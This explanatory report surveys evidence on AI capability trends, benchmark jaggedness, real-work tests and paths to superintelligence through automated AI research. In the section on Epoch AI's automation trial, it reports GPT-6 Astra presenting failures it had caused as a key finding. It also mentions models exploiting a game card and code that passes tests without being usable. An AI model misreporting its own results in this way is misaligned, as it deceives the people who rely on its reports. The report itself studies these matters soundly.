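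Forecasters can also predict when a model will pass a threshold. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend in time horizons to a working day of 8 hours, a week of 40, a month of 167 and a year of 2,000. If the time horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, models will succeed at half of month-long tasks by about the middle of 2027 and half of year-long tasks by the middle of 2028.

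This calculation requires the trend to stay straight on the scale we use, but it doesn't require each doubling to be an equal gain in ability. A straight line through the horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reaches a month-long task after about four and a half years if we plot the horizons in minutes, but after seven months if we plot their logarithms. Two models are far too few for a real forecast, but METR compared linear and exponential trends using models from 2019 to early 2025, and the exponential fitted much better.

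Another advantage of threshold forecasts is that we can check them. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Models had reached about 40 hours by November.

A trend can still change beyond the range of the data. Nguyen and Fithian warn that among longer tasks, difficulty may rise unusually fast or slowly with the time people need to complete them, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. Even a perfect unit would not prevent this. Dollars have equal steps and a true zero, but a commenter on Lewis's essay points out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

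Claims about speed and distance depend most on equal steps. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison uses index points, and the best models were at about 150 in autumn 2025. If each point above 150 represents half as much ability as a point below it, there was no acceleration. Statements that AI is halfway to human level, or that one release was a bigger leap than another, also assume that the points are equal.

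Superintelligence is also hard to forecast because nobody knows where the threshold is. At 14 points a year, the best model would go from 174 to 200 on the index in a little under two years. We don't know whether a model at 200 would outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything or only be extremely good at the kinds of tasks in today's benchmarks.

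## Uneven abilities compared with humans

Premise 5 is that AI keeps improving past human level in every ability that matters. The common factor can't show whether this is happening, because it only compares models with one another. Models can be far above people at some things and below them at others, which researchers often call "jaggedness". To measure jaggedness, we need people's scores on the same tests.

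### People on the same index

In September 2026, researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index by adding people as test-takers, and found that a single scale couldn't fit both people and models. Most people solve almost all simple visual puzzles but do no better than guessing on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single scale has to place one group above the other, so its predictions are wrong for one of the two kinds of test.

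The researchers therefore gave each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and gave each benchmark four weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it depends on each ability. The predicted score is roughly

g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where g is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function from the original index. A computer estimates the abilities, weights and difficulties together. The researchers then named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it and on little else.

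The human test-takers form nine groups. Average people, skilled generalists and experts in the relevant field each appear both as individuals and as committees. The other three groups are top performers and two levels of high-school student.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models at the end of August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of chemistry and biology | above all nine human groups | already passed |
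| Agentic capabilities | freelance projects, difficult programming tasks | about level with skilled generalists | pass committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | abstract and visual puzzles | above average people, below experts | reach experts by spring 2027, pass top performers by mid-2028 |
| Older question-answering tests | reading and common-sense questions | below people, but almost no recent models have taken these tests | none |

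The models have a large lead over humans in science. On a chemistry test where experts with doctorates scored 43%, the best model scored 81%. But every model since 2023 scores above every human group on the science scale, even though the chatbots of 2023 were not better scientists than the experts. The researchers think the scale mostly measures how widely a test-taker can recall facts.

The data behind the index are thin, with only 6% of the table of scores filled and about six scores per test-taker. When the researchers fitted the equation with no further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of abilities. They then assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, that committees are at least as good as their members, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. The last assumption builds some progress into the trend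 that the projections extend.

With these assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the four abilities, but four of the runs placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below average people at abstract puzzles and were about to overtake every human group at agentic work. Both placements fit the scores equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

Some of the human groups are also very small. On the hardest questions in one mathematics benchmark, the skilled generalist group is one computer science doctoral student who doesn't especially like mathematics, and the expert group is one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On one visual test, the group for average people is three volunteers. The projected dates are therefore rough guesses. The finding that one scale isn't enough is better supported, because four abilities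 predicted left-out scores far better than one did.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) studied the models' weaknesses more directly by testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. For example, models had to say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The first question in each group was included only if at least three out of four people solved it and at least one model failed it.

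The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92%, and Claude Fable 5.2 got 74%.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, a 97.8% chance of success on each try would give it 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). Its actual result is better because it fails a few questions nearly every time and almost never fails the rest. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions they always get wrong and the rest from questions they sometimes get wrong.

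Nobody measured how consistent people are. The people answered only the first question in each group, once each, with pen and paper, and got 91% right, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try. If their errors were independent, a person with that success rate would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time. The 86% is a good reason not to leave models unsupervised where every answer matters, but it doesn't show they are less reliable than people.

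Different tasks appear to be hard for models and for people. People were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%), while models scored 83% on visual questions and 98% on mathematics and rule-following. People answered a larger set of questions than the models, so only the ranking of categories can be compared, not the scores. The reversal also appears in narrower categories. For example, models almost always solved the logical deductions that people found hardest.

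Visual errors, mostly miscounts and misjudged positions or directions, accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. More reasoning barely helped with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistent success rate rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. A model that misreads a picture probably starts from the wrong facts, however long it reasons.

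Haznitrama and colleagues found something similar in a test that involved searching boxes for hidden tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 when it also got a text description that added no new information. People mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, whereas the models made mistakes even though they had access to the full history.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) suggests that inconsistency alone does not explain some of AI models' visual errors. People can solve all 2,876 of its questions, but the best of eight models answered only 65.6% correctly within three tries. If inconsistency were the only cause, three tries should have fixed most of the errors.

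### Ten abilities and a zero

Another way to compare models with people is to check the abilities that human intelligence tests measure one at a time. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of factor analysis. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means matching a well-educated adult.

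| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but three of the ten abilities didn't improve. Both models scored 4 on retrieval, because they made up facts, and 0 on storing long-term memories.

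The profile is useful for finding where AI falls short of people, but it can't show how far AI exceeds them. A model that proves famous theorems gets 10 points for mathematics, the same as a model that can do calculus. The two models tested are also well behind the best systems of late 2026, so their lower scores are a poor guide to what AI can't do now.

### Learning and remembering during use

These models score zero for storing memories because developers normally stop changing the numbers in the network after training, so each new conversation starts with the same network. Anything the model learns later has to fit into its context, the text it can take into account at one time. When a long task fills the context, software condenses the older text into a summary, and the model can also save notes to a file.

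An employee who has spent six months at a company knows which customers pay late and which parts of the software tend to break. A model has this information only if it or someone else has written it down and the model reads those notes.

People who think AI is missing an ingredient most often point to this kind of learning. One reason is that it didn't improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while most other abilities did. Another is that it could make up for other weaknesses. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that a system that starts out bad at a job could still learn to do it. Without such learning, developers have to find and fix each weakness themselves. It is also the ability that Chollet and Bouchard regard as intelligence itself.

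But models might be able to learn this way without changing their networks, by using good notes and a long context. Researchers have tested this by giving models unfamiliar games.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by a rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. Models that only predicted text did badly even on the first version, but reasoning models made progress. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored about 92% on the second version, according to the marketing agency Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026). The average person gets about 60%.

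The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to reach the goal. People have solved every game. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, which let a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations. At low reasoning effort, the difference was larger, 17.5% against 98.0%.

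The network was the same in both conditions, so most of the difference must come from what the model could retain, which supports the view that memory is a bottleneck. But OpenAI removed the bottleneck, at least for the length of a game, by adding software around the model rather than using a new kind of network.

GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. With OpenAI's features, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. The comparison is with about 500 members of the public, so it doesn't show how the model would compare with expert puzzle-solvers. It also doesn't count the vast amount of text the model learned from before it saw the games.

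ARC Prize doesn't call GPT-6 Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of the real world has neither.

### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests how well models learn over repeated attempts at a game. They play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model can take notes and is told that only its last few playthroughs count.

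In July 2026, leading models showed no improvement over as many as 30 playthroughs of a deck-based game, and completed far fewer objectives than an expert, who completed 20. The main problem was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck until the day ends. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for a player making random moves. The models also tried few different decks, even though they had plenty of practice games. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

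Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* separates learning from initial skill by comparing the better of a model's scores in two games after eight practice games with the better of its scores in two games without practice. In July, the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two to three. Since GPT-6 Astra, leading models have also scored above the median score of 13 people who learned the game under similar conditions.

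Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra at first got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Finding this exploit was a discovery, but it let players skip much of what the benchmark was supposed to test, so Epoch AI banned the card.

Models still seem to stop learning early. Epoch AI gave some of them 16 practice games instead of eight and found little further benefit, although people can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game. An outside audit in July found that the models' notes were full of irrelevant anecdotes and contained uncorrected contradictions. Epoch AI declined to make the models reorganise their notes because it considers good note-keeping part of the ability it wants to measure. The benchmark may therefore understate what models could learn with better software.

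Learning a game over ten playthroughs is also a long way from learning a job over several years. These results show that models can learn something useful without changes to the network, but not how much a model could accumulate before its notes became too long or disorganised to help.

### What closed the gaps

In the first half of 2026, both games looked like good evidence that models lacked an essential ability. Within months, models had nearly perfect scores on one game and had begun to learn from practice on the other. This could be because the models improved in general, or because developers trained them for this kind of task.

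Some evidence suggests that developers targeted ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5's score on it rose sharply before GPT-6 Astra's did. According to The Decoder, Anthropic didn't explain the jump, but specially labelled data and reinforcement learning are plausible causes, and independent tests suggested smaller gains elsewhere. Outside developers had also built software specifically for the benchmark's games. By the end of July, one such system had solved all the public games for about $3,000, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

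But GPT-6 Astra also improved on many other tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. Developers have known about the Earthborne Rangers benchmark since July, but they are much less likely to have trained models specifically for it than for ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI found that models could barely win the card game Slay the Spire earlier in the year, but by October were winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

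Some skill at exploring, planning and taking notes probably carried over from one of these games to another, since developers are unlikely to have trained separately for each one at the same time. But all the games have definite rules and a clear measure of success, which makes them similar to the tasks that reinforcement learning already handles well.

Vision shows a different pattern. On *Humanity's First Exam*, we can compare successive versions of the same model on the stricter measure of consistency:

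| Questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 31% | 62% |
| Space and position | 33% | 74% |
| Mathematics and rule-following | 71% | 83% |
| Reasoning and language | 82% | 83% |

The model improved most where it had been weakest. This is partly because high scores have less room to rise, but the pattern remains on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near the top. On that scale, vision gains 1.3 units and mathematics 0.7. A rise in a single general ability wouldn't obviously produce such different gains. Anthropic probably did specific work on images, though it can't have trained the model on these exact questions, because Google published the benchmark only after the model's release.

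This is evidence that the abilities are separate, but also that a separate ability can catch up quickly. People who hold the many-abilities view therefore can't assume that today's weaknesses will last, though removing them may take deliberate work that people who hold the one-ability view don't expect. Pictures and games are easy to produce in large numbers and easy to score, so progress on them is weaker evidence about abilities that are hard to practise.

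### One weak ability among strong ones

How much a remaining weakness matters depends on the task. Suppose a task needs five abilities and fails if any one of them fails. If each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of success is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Now take a system with four abilities at 99% and one at 30%. Its chance is

0.99⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 29%

although its average ability is still 85%. Making the four strong abilities perfect would raise the chance only to 30%. Raising the weak one from 30% to 60% would double it to 58%. A system like this could improve on most benchmarks for years without becoming much more useful for the task, then become useful quite suddenly when developers fixed its one weakness.

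*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the ten-ability profile by using averages that penalise low scores. One is the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. In memory retrieval, GPT-5 scores 67 out of 100 for producing ideas fluently and 0 for avoiding made-up facts. The ordinary average of these two scores is 33.5, while their geometric mean is practically zero.

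Unlike the example, many tasks let a strong ability stand in for a weak one, which is why GPT-5 was useful even though it scored zero for storing memories. A model that reads screenshots badly can often read the web page's code instead, and one that miscounts can write a program to count. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game and another program to predict how the guards would move. If any one of the five abilities in the example were enough to complete the task, the uneven system would almost never fail.

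The four-ability index adds the abilities together, which assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A model that is excellent at science and poor at abstract puzzles can get the same predicted score as one fairly good at both. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. We therefore can't use the index to tell which tasks a model would fail because of a single weakness.

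Repeated attempts can also make up for a weakness, as long as someone can tell when an attempt has worked. If the system can try the 30% step four times, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and its chance at the whole task rises from 29% to 73%. Retrying is often possible in programming and mathematics, where a program can check each try. It's much harder when running an organisation, where a bad decision may take years to show and the organisation can't go back and choose differently.

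## From test scores to paid and real-world work

Outside programming and mathematics, software often can't check the quality of work, but customers can refuse to pay for bad work. Paid work is therefore a useful test of premise 5, that AI keeps improving past human level in every ability that matters.

It also bears on whether AI will be transformative, meaning that it makes the economy or science advance several times faster. This depends on adoption as well as ability. If a model could do 40% of an industry's work, but companies had handed over only a tenth of that, it would be doing 4% of the work. Premise 5 concerns only the 40%. An economy that has barely changed is therefore weak evidence that models lack ability. A technology can also be transformative without being intelligent, as electricity was.

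### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete projects that professionals have already done, mostly for paying clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on the freelancing site Upwork and dropped those that involve physical work, take a long time to show results, or produce work that judges can't easily inspect in a web browser. Then they bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers and added some projects found elsewhere. After several rounds of review, they had 240 projects. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

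The AI agent gets the written brief and the input files, such as photographs of a pair of earbuds to turn into an animated 3D model. Three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects (2.5%). These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000. Agents delivered eight-second videos when the brief asked for eight minutes, and drew houses that changed appearance from one view to the next.

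The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this means little when almost all the work fails. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues did recheck all the accepted work, and expected agreement to fall as AI's work became more complex.

The best score was still only 4% in February 2026 (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). By July it had reached 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model had scored 41.3%, or 99 of the 240 projects.

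Better tools and more time account for some of the rise. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. But Brand and Burnham report that the organisers had fixed both problems before Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4%, so most of the rise came afterwards.

### The same models on the capability index

The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is compatible with the steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index, even though it looks far more dramatic. On the S-shaped curve behind the index, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index and completed 1.7% of the freelance projects, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 and completed 41.3%. If we draw the curve through those two results, each index point raises the odds by about 17%, and we can calculate what the models in between should have scored.

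| Model | Capability index | Projects predicted by the curve | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | (used to fit the curve) | 1.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 13% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 17% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | (used to fit the curve) | 41.3% |

The index values for the two middle models are the ones Lee reported when GPT-6 Astra came out. The predictions are a little low but not bad, given that GPT-5 had the poorer tools. On these projects at least, gains on ordinary benchmarks came with gains on paid work. The improvement was hard to see at first because a model can get much better and still fail nearly every project.

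Two models are very little evidence for a curve, and the latest step doesn't look like a uniform rise in ability. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the odds of completing a freelance project roughly tripled. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the score rose from 65.6% to 74.2%, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 1.5. The freelance projects lean heavily towards design, video and other visual work, and Fable 5.2 was also much better at vision, scoring 73.4% on a test of reading charts, compared with 44.8% for Fable 5.1. The larger gain on freelance projects is what we'd expect if poor vision had been the main obstacle in many of them.

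Even a score of 100% wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work, because the index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. These jobs are also among the hardest for AI to practise with automatic scoring.

Brand and Burnham compare the index with two other tests of professional work. In February, the best model matched or beat a professional on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, which experts devised for 44 occupations. The best score on APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, was 30%. The APEX-Agents score is lower even though its tasks are shorter, taking a person about two hours compared with about seven for GDPval. APEX-Agents makes the model search through folders full of irrelevant files, whereas GDPval supplies only the files it needs. Experts also revised the APEX-Agents tasks to make them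 harder for models.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work.

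GPT-6 Astra made one of its mistakes in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It capped their output length so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up an unwritten style from examples.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the capability index, and found that none met the standard for an employee. So the model that completes 41% of freelance projects still can't do this work unsupervised. A freelance brief contains nearly everything the worker needs to know, while an employee is expected to know what the organisation cares about.

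The test also understates how much AI already does at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now leave part of that work to AI. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay well below 100% while AI takes over more of the work.

### Code that passes its tests

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to solve a real problem from an open-source software project, and its solutions are checked with automatic tests. Maintainers of such projects apply a stricter standard because they have to maintain the code afterwards. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing who or what had written them. All but a few of the solutions had passed the automatic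 tests.

Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also had them review 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests weren't good enough to use. Some were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

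Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject other solutions that work. METR looked for this in a small sample and found it in only one of 27 problems.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and much of the improvement between the last few Claude models had been in code quality. The maintainers' scores seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the best model at each date.

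### Trials of developer productivity

A maintainer's verdict on finished code doesn't measure whether AI saves programmers time. The best-known experiment on time savings is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster.

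METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten returning developers, with a 95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a 6% speedup for the whole sample.

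These figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they'd have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If developers hold back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to about 17%. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep people whose time was valuable.

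METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its own data very weak evidence of how much. The experiment has become hard to run because so many developers now depend on the tools. That dependence suggests AI is useful to them, but developers in the first trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

Writing code faster may not deliver software much faster. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* argues that teams still have to decide what to build, then review and test the code. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 70% as long as before.

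### Revenue and hiring

Companies are paying for AI. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion by July 2026, sooner than the superforecasters in Todd's review expected. Customers wouldn't keep spending this much on something that only did well on tests.

But revenue doesn't measure how general a model is. A company could earn billions from a system that only writes code, and a superintelligence that nobody outside the laboratory uses would earn nothing. Sales also seem likely to be concentrated in a few fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think that the best models already aren't worth their price for many tasks, and they expect AI's impact to become even more uneven.

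Employment figures are harder to interpret. If companies hire fewer white-collar workers, AI may be doing the work new hires would have done. But companies might also hold back because they expect AI to do the work soon, or because they hired too many people during the pandemic. Even if AI alone caused the drop, it could have done so by doing a few common tasks well, so we couldn't infer from the figures whether it had general ability.

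### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known argument for a slow transformation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that developing useful products and adopting them both take much longer than inventing better AI methods. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around the motors.

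On this view, benchmarks measure progress only in the first stage. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Organisations also have to find out where a model is reliable, and they are cautious in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of people's work to become specifying and supervising what AI does.

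They also question premise 5 directly. They think AI can't outperform people by much at some tasks, such as forecasting political events, because the world is unpredictable and people can use AI tools too. This may well be true of particular tasks, but the definition of superintelligence only requires a system to do better than large groups of experts on virtually all tasks.

Late in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several *AI 2027* authors, who expect superintelligence much sooner. Both sides agreed that models would probably soon reach the ceiling on most existing benchmarks, and that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed soon. High test scores therefore don't refute the normal-technology view. Its defenders have to argue that strong AGI isn't close, or that people won't deploy it quickly.

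The freelance results are some evidence against the first claim, that benchmark gains mostly fail to carry over to real projects, because the best score rose sixteenfold in 13 months. Hong and colleagues also offer an explanation for the weak economic effect that doesn't depend on slow adoption. Work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, so it saves little. Once a model meets all the requirements, people can hand the task over to it, as Epoch AI did with its charts.

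That reply works best for tasks that someone can hand over whole. A client can replace a freelance illustrator without changing anything else, but a hospital can't replace a department that way. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the management professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

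Science has the same division. A proof is useful as soon as someone has checked it, so AI could change mathematics within months of becoming able to do it. But a new drug needs years of clinical trials, however quickly a model designed it.

### A lag or a permanent gap

If performance on real work only lags behind benchmarks, it should follow the same path some time later. If there's a permanent gap, real-work scores should level off while test scores keep rising. The table shows both cases for a hypothetical test score that rises along an S-shaped curve from 50% to 95% over three years. In the first case, real work follows two years behind. In the second, models can never do more than 40% of what the test score suggests.

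| Year | Test score | Real work with a two-year lag | Real work with a permanent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 20% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 29% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 38% |

In year 1 the two cases are almost indistinguishable. Even if real work only lags behind the test, the gap between them grows at first, from 38 points to 46, so a widening gap doesn't prove that it is permanent. The two cases diverge only when test scores near their maximum.

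The gap on freelance projects looks temporary so far. The best score in November was still well below the 74% that a model had reached in February on GDPval, a tidier test. Freelance scores are therefore more than nine months behind, but they are catching up quickly. The series of scores on Epoch AI's internal work is too short to show whether the gap there is temporary. No comparable series exists for managing a team or keeping a client over several years, so there could be a permanent gap that no one has measured.

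A two-year pause in new models would help distinguish slow adoption from missing ability. Companies would keep finding uses for the models they had, so any adoption lag would shrink. Tasks the models couldn't do, however companies reorganised their work, would stay undone. Lower prices would also reduce the lag. Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1. The price cut makes the model worth using for somewhat less valuable work but doesn't make it more capable.

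## Whether automated AI research would close the remaining gaps

Suppose models still can't manage a team or run a business several years from now. Premise 6 is that this gap might not last long, because models that are good at AI research could work out how to train the missing abilities. It would then matter little for the arrival of superintelligence whether AI has one general ability or many separate ones.

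Automated AI research would close the remaining gaps only if AI made research much faster and the faster research produced the abilities that models lack, as well as improving the ones they have. There is now fairly good evidence that research is getting faster, but it's much harder to tell whether it will produce the missing abilities.

### From coding to everything else

The scenario *AI 2027* gives the best-known version of the argument. In it, models become good enough to do all the programming at an AI company, then take over the research, find better training methods, and use them to build even better AI researchers. According to Reed, *AI 2027* predicts that full automation of coding will lead within a year to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task".

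DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) calls this process recursive improvement and lists it as one of four pathways to superintelligence. All four could operate at once, and automated researchers could also speed up the other three.

| Pathway | What happens | What automated researchers could add |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | developers put more compute into the same kind of system | algorithms that get more out of the compute |
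| Paradigm shift | someone finds a fundamentally different way to build AI | a faster search for the new method |
| Collectives of agents | many AI systems together do what none could do alone | a large research organisation made of AI systems |
| Recursive improvement | AI improves the process that produces AI | more of the research, with each generation |

Recursive improvement could in principle make growth faster than exponential. Suppose it takes 12 months to build the first improved generation, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into two years, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months. Genewein and colleagues expect something to slow the process long before that.

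The philosopher Toby Ord identifies one such limit in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. If a training run always takes at least a month, the example has five generations in the first two years and about 12 a year after that. That would still be extraordinarily fast if each generation were a real improvement.

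### Why Lambert expects better engineering but similar models

Lambert accepts much of this argument. He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at engineering for large clusters of graphics processors, because speed and cost are easy to check. An agent can change the training software, measure how much text each processor handles per second, and keep the change if that rate rises. He also thinks AI could automate research on the text-prediction stage of training in two to three years, at least for the architecture and data of models like today's.

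He still doubts that easier experiments will change the nature of the models. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay he had published earlier in 2026 in his newsletter Interconnects, explains why. It argues that AI will help to improve AI, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive.

Some of the friction comes from optimizing narrow targets. Agents are already good at lowering a model's prediction error, but lower error doesn't always make the model more useful to users. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar hopes during his doctorate for AutoML, an effort to automate the choice of network designs and settings, but says it never changed his job.

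Running more agents in parallel also has limits. A researcher gets a lot out of three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone could for 300 or 400. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Experiments need expensive computers, so people will still argue over who gets to use them. Lambert doubts that a company would hand billions of dollars' worth of computing to agents working alone.

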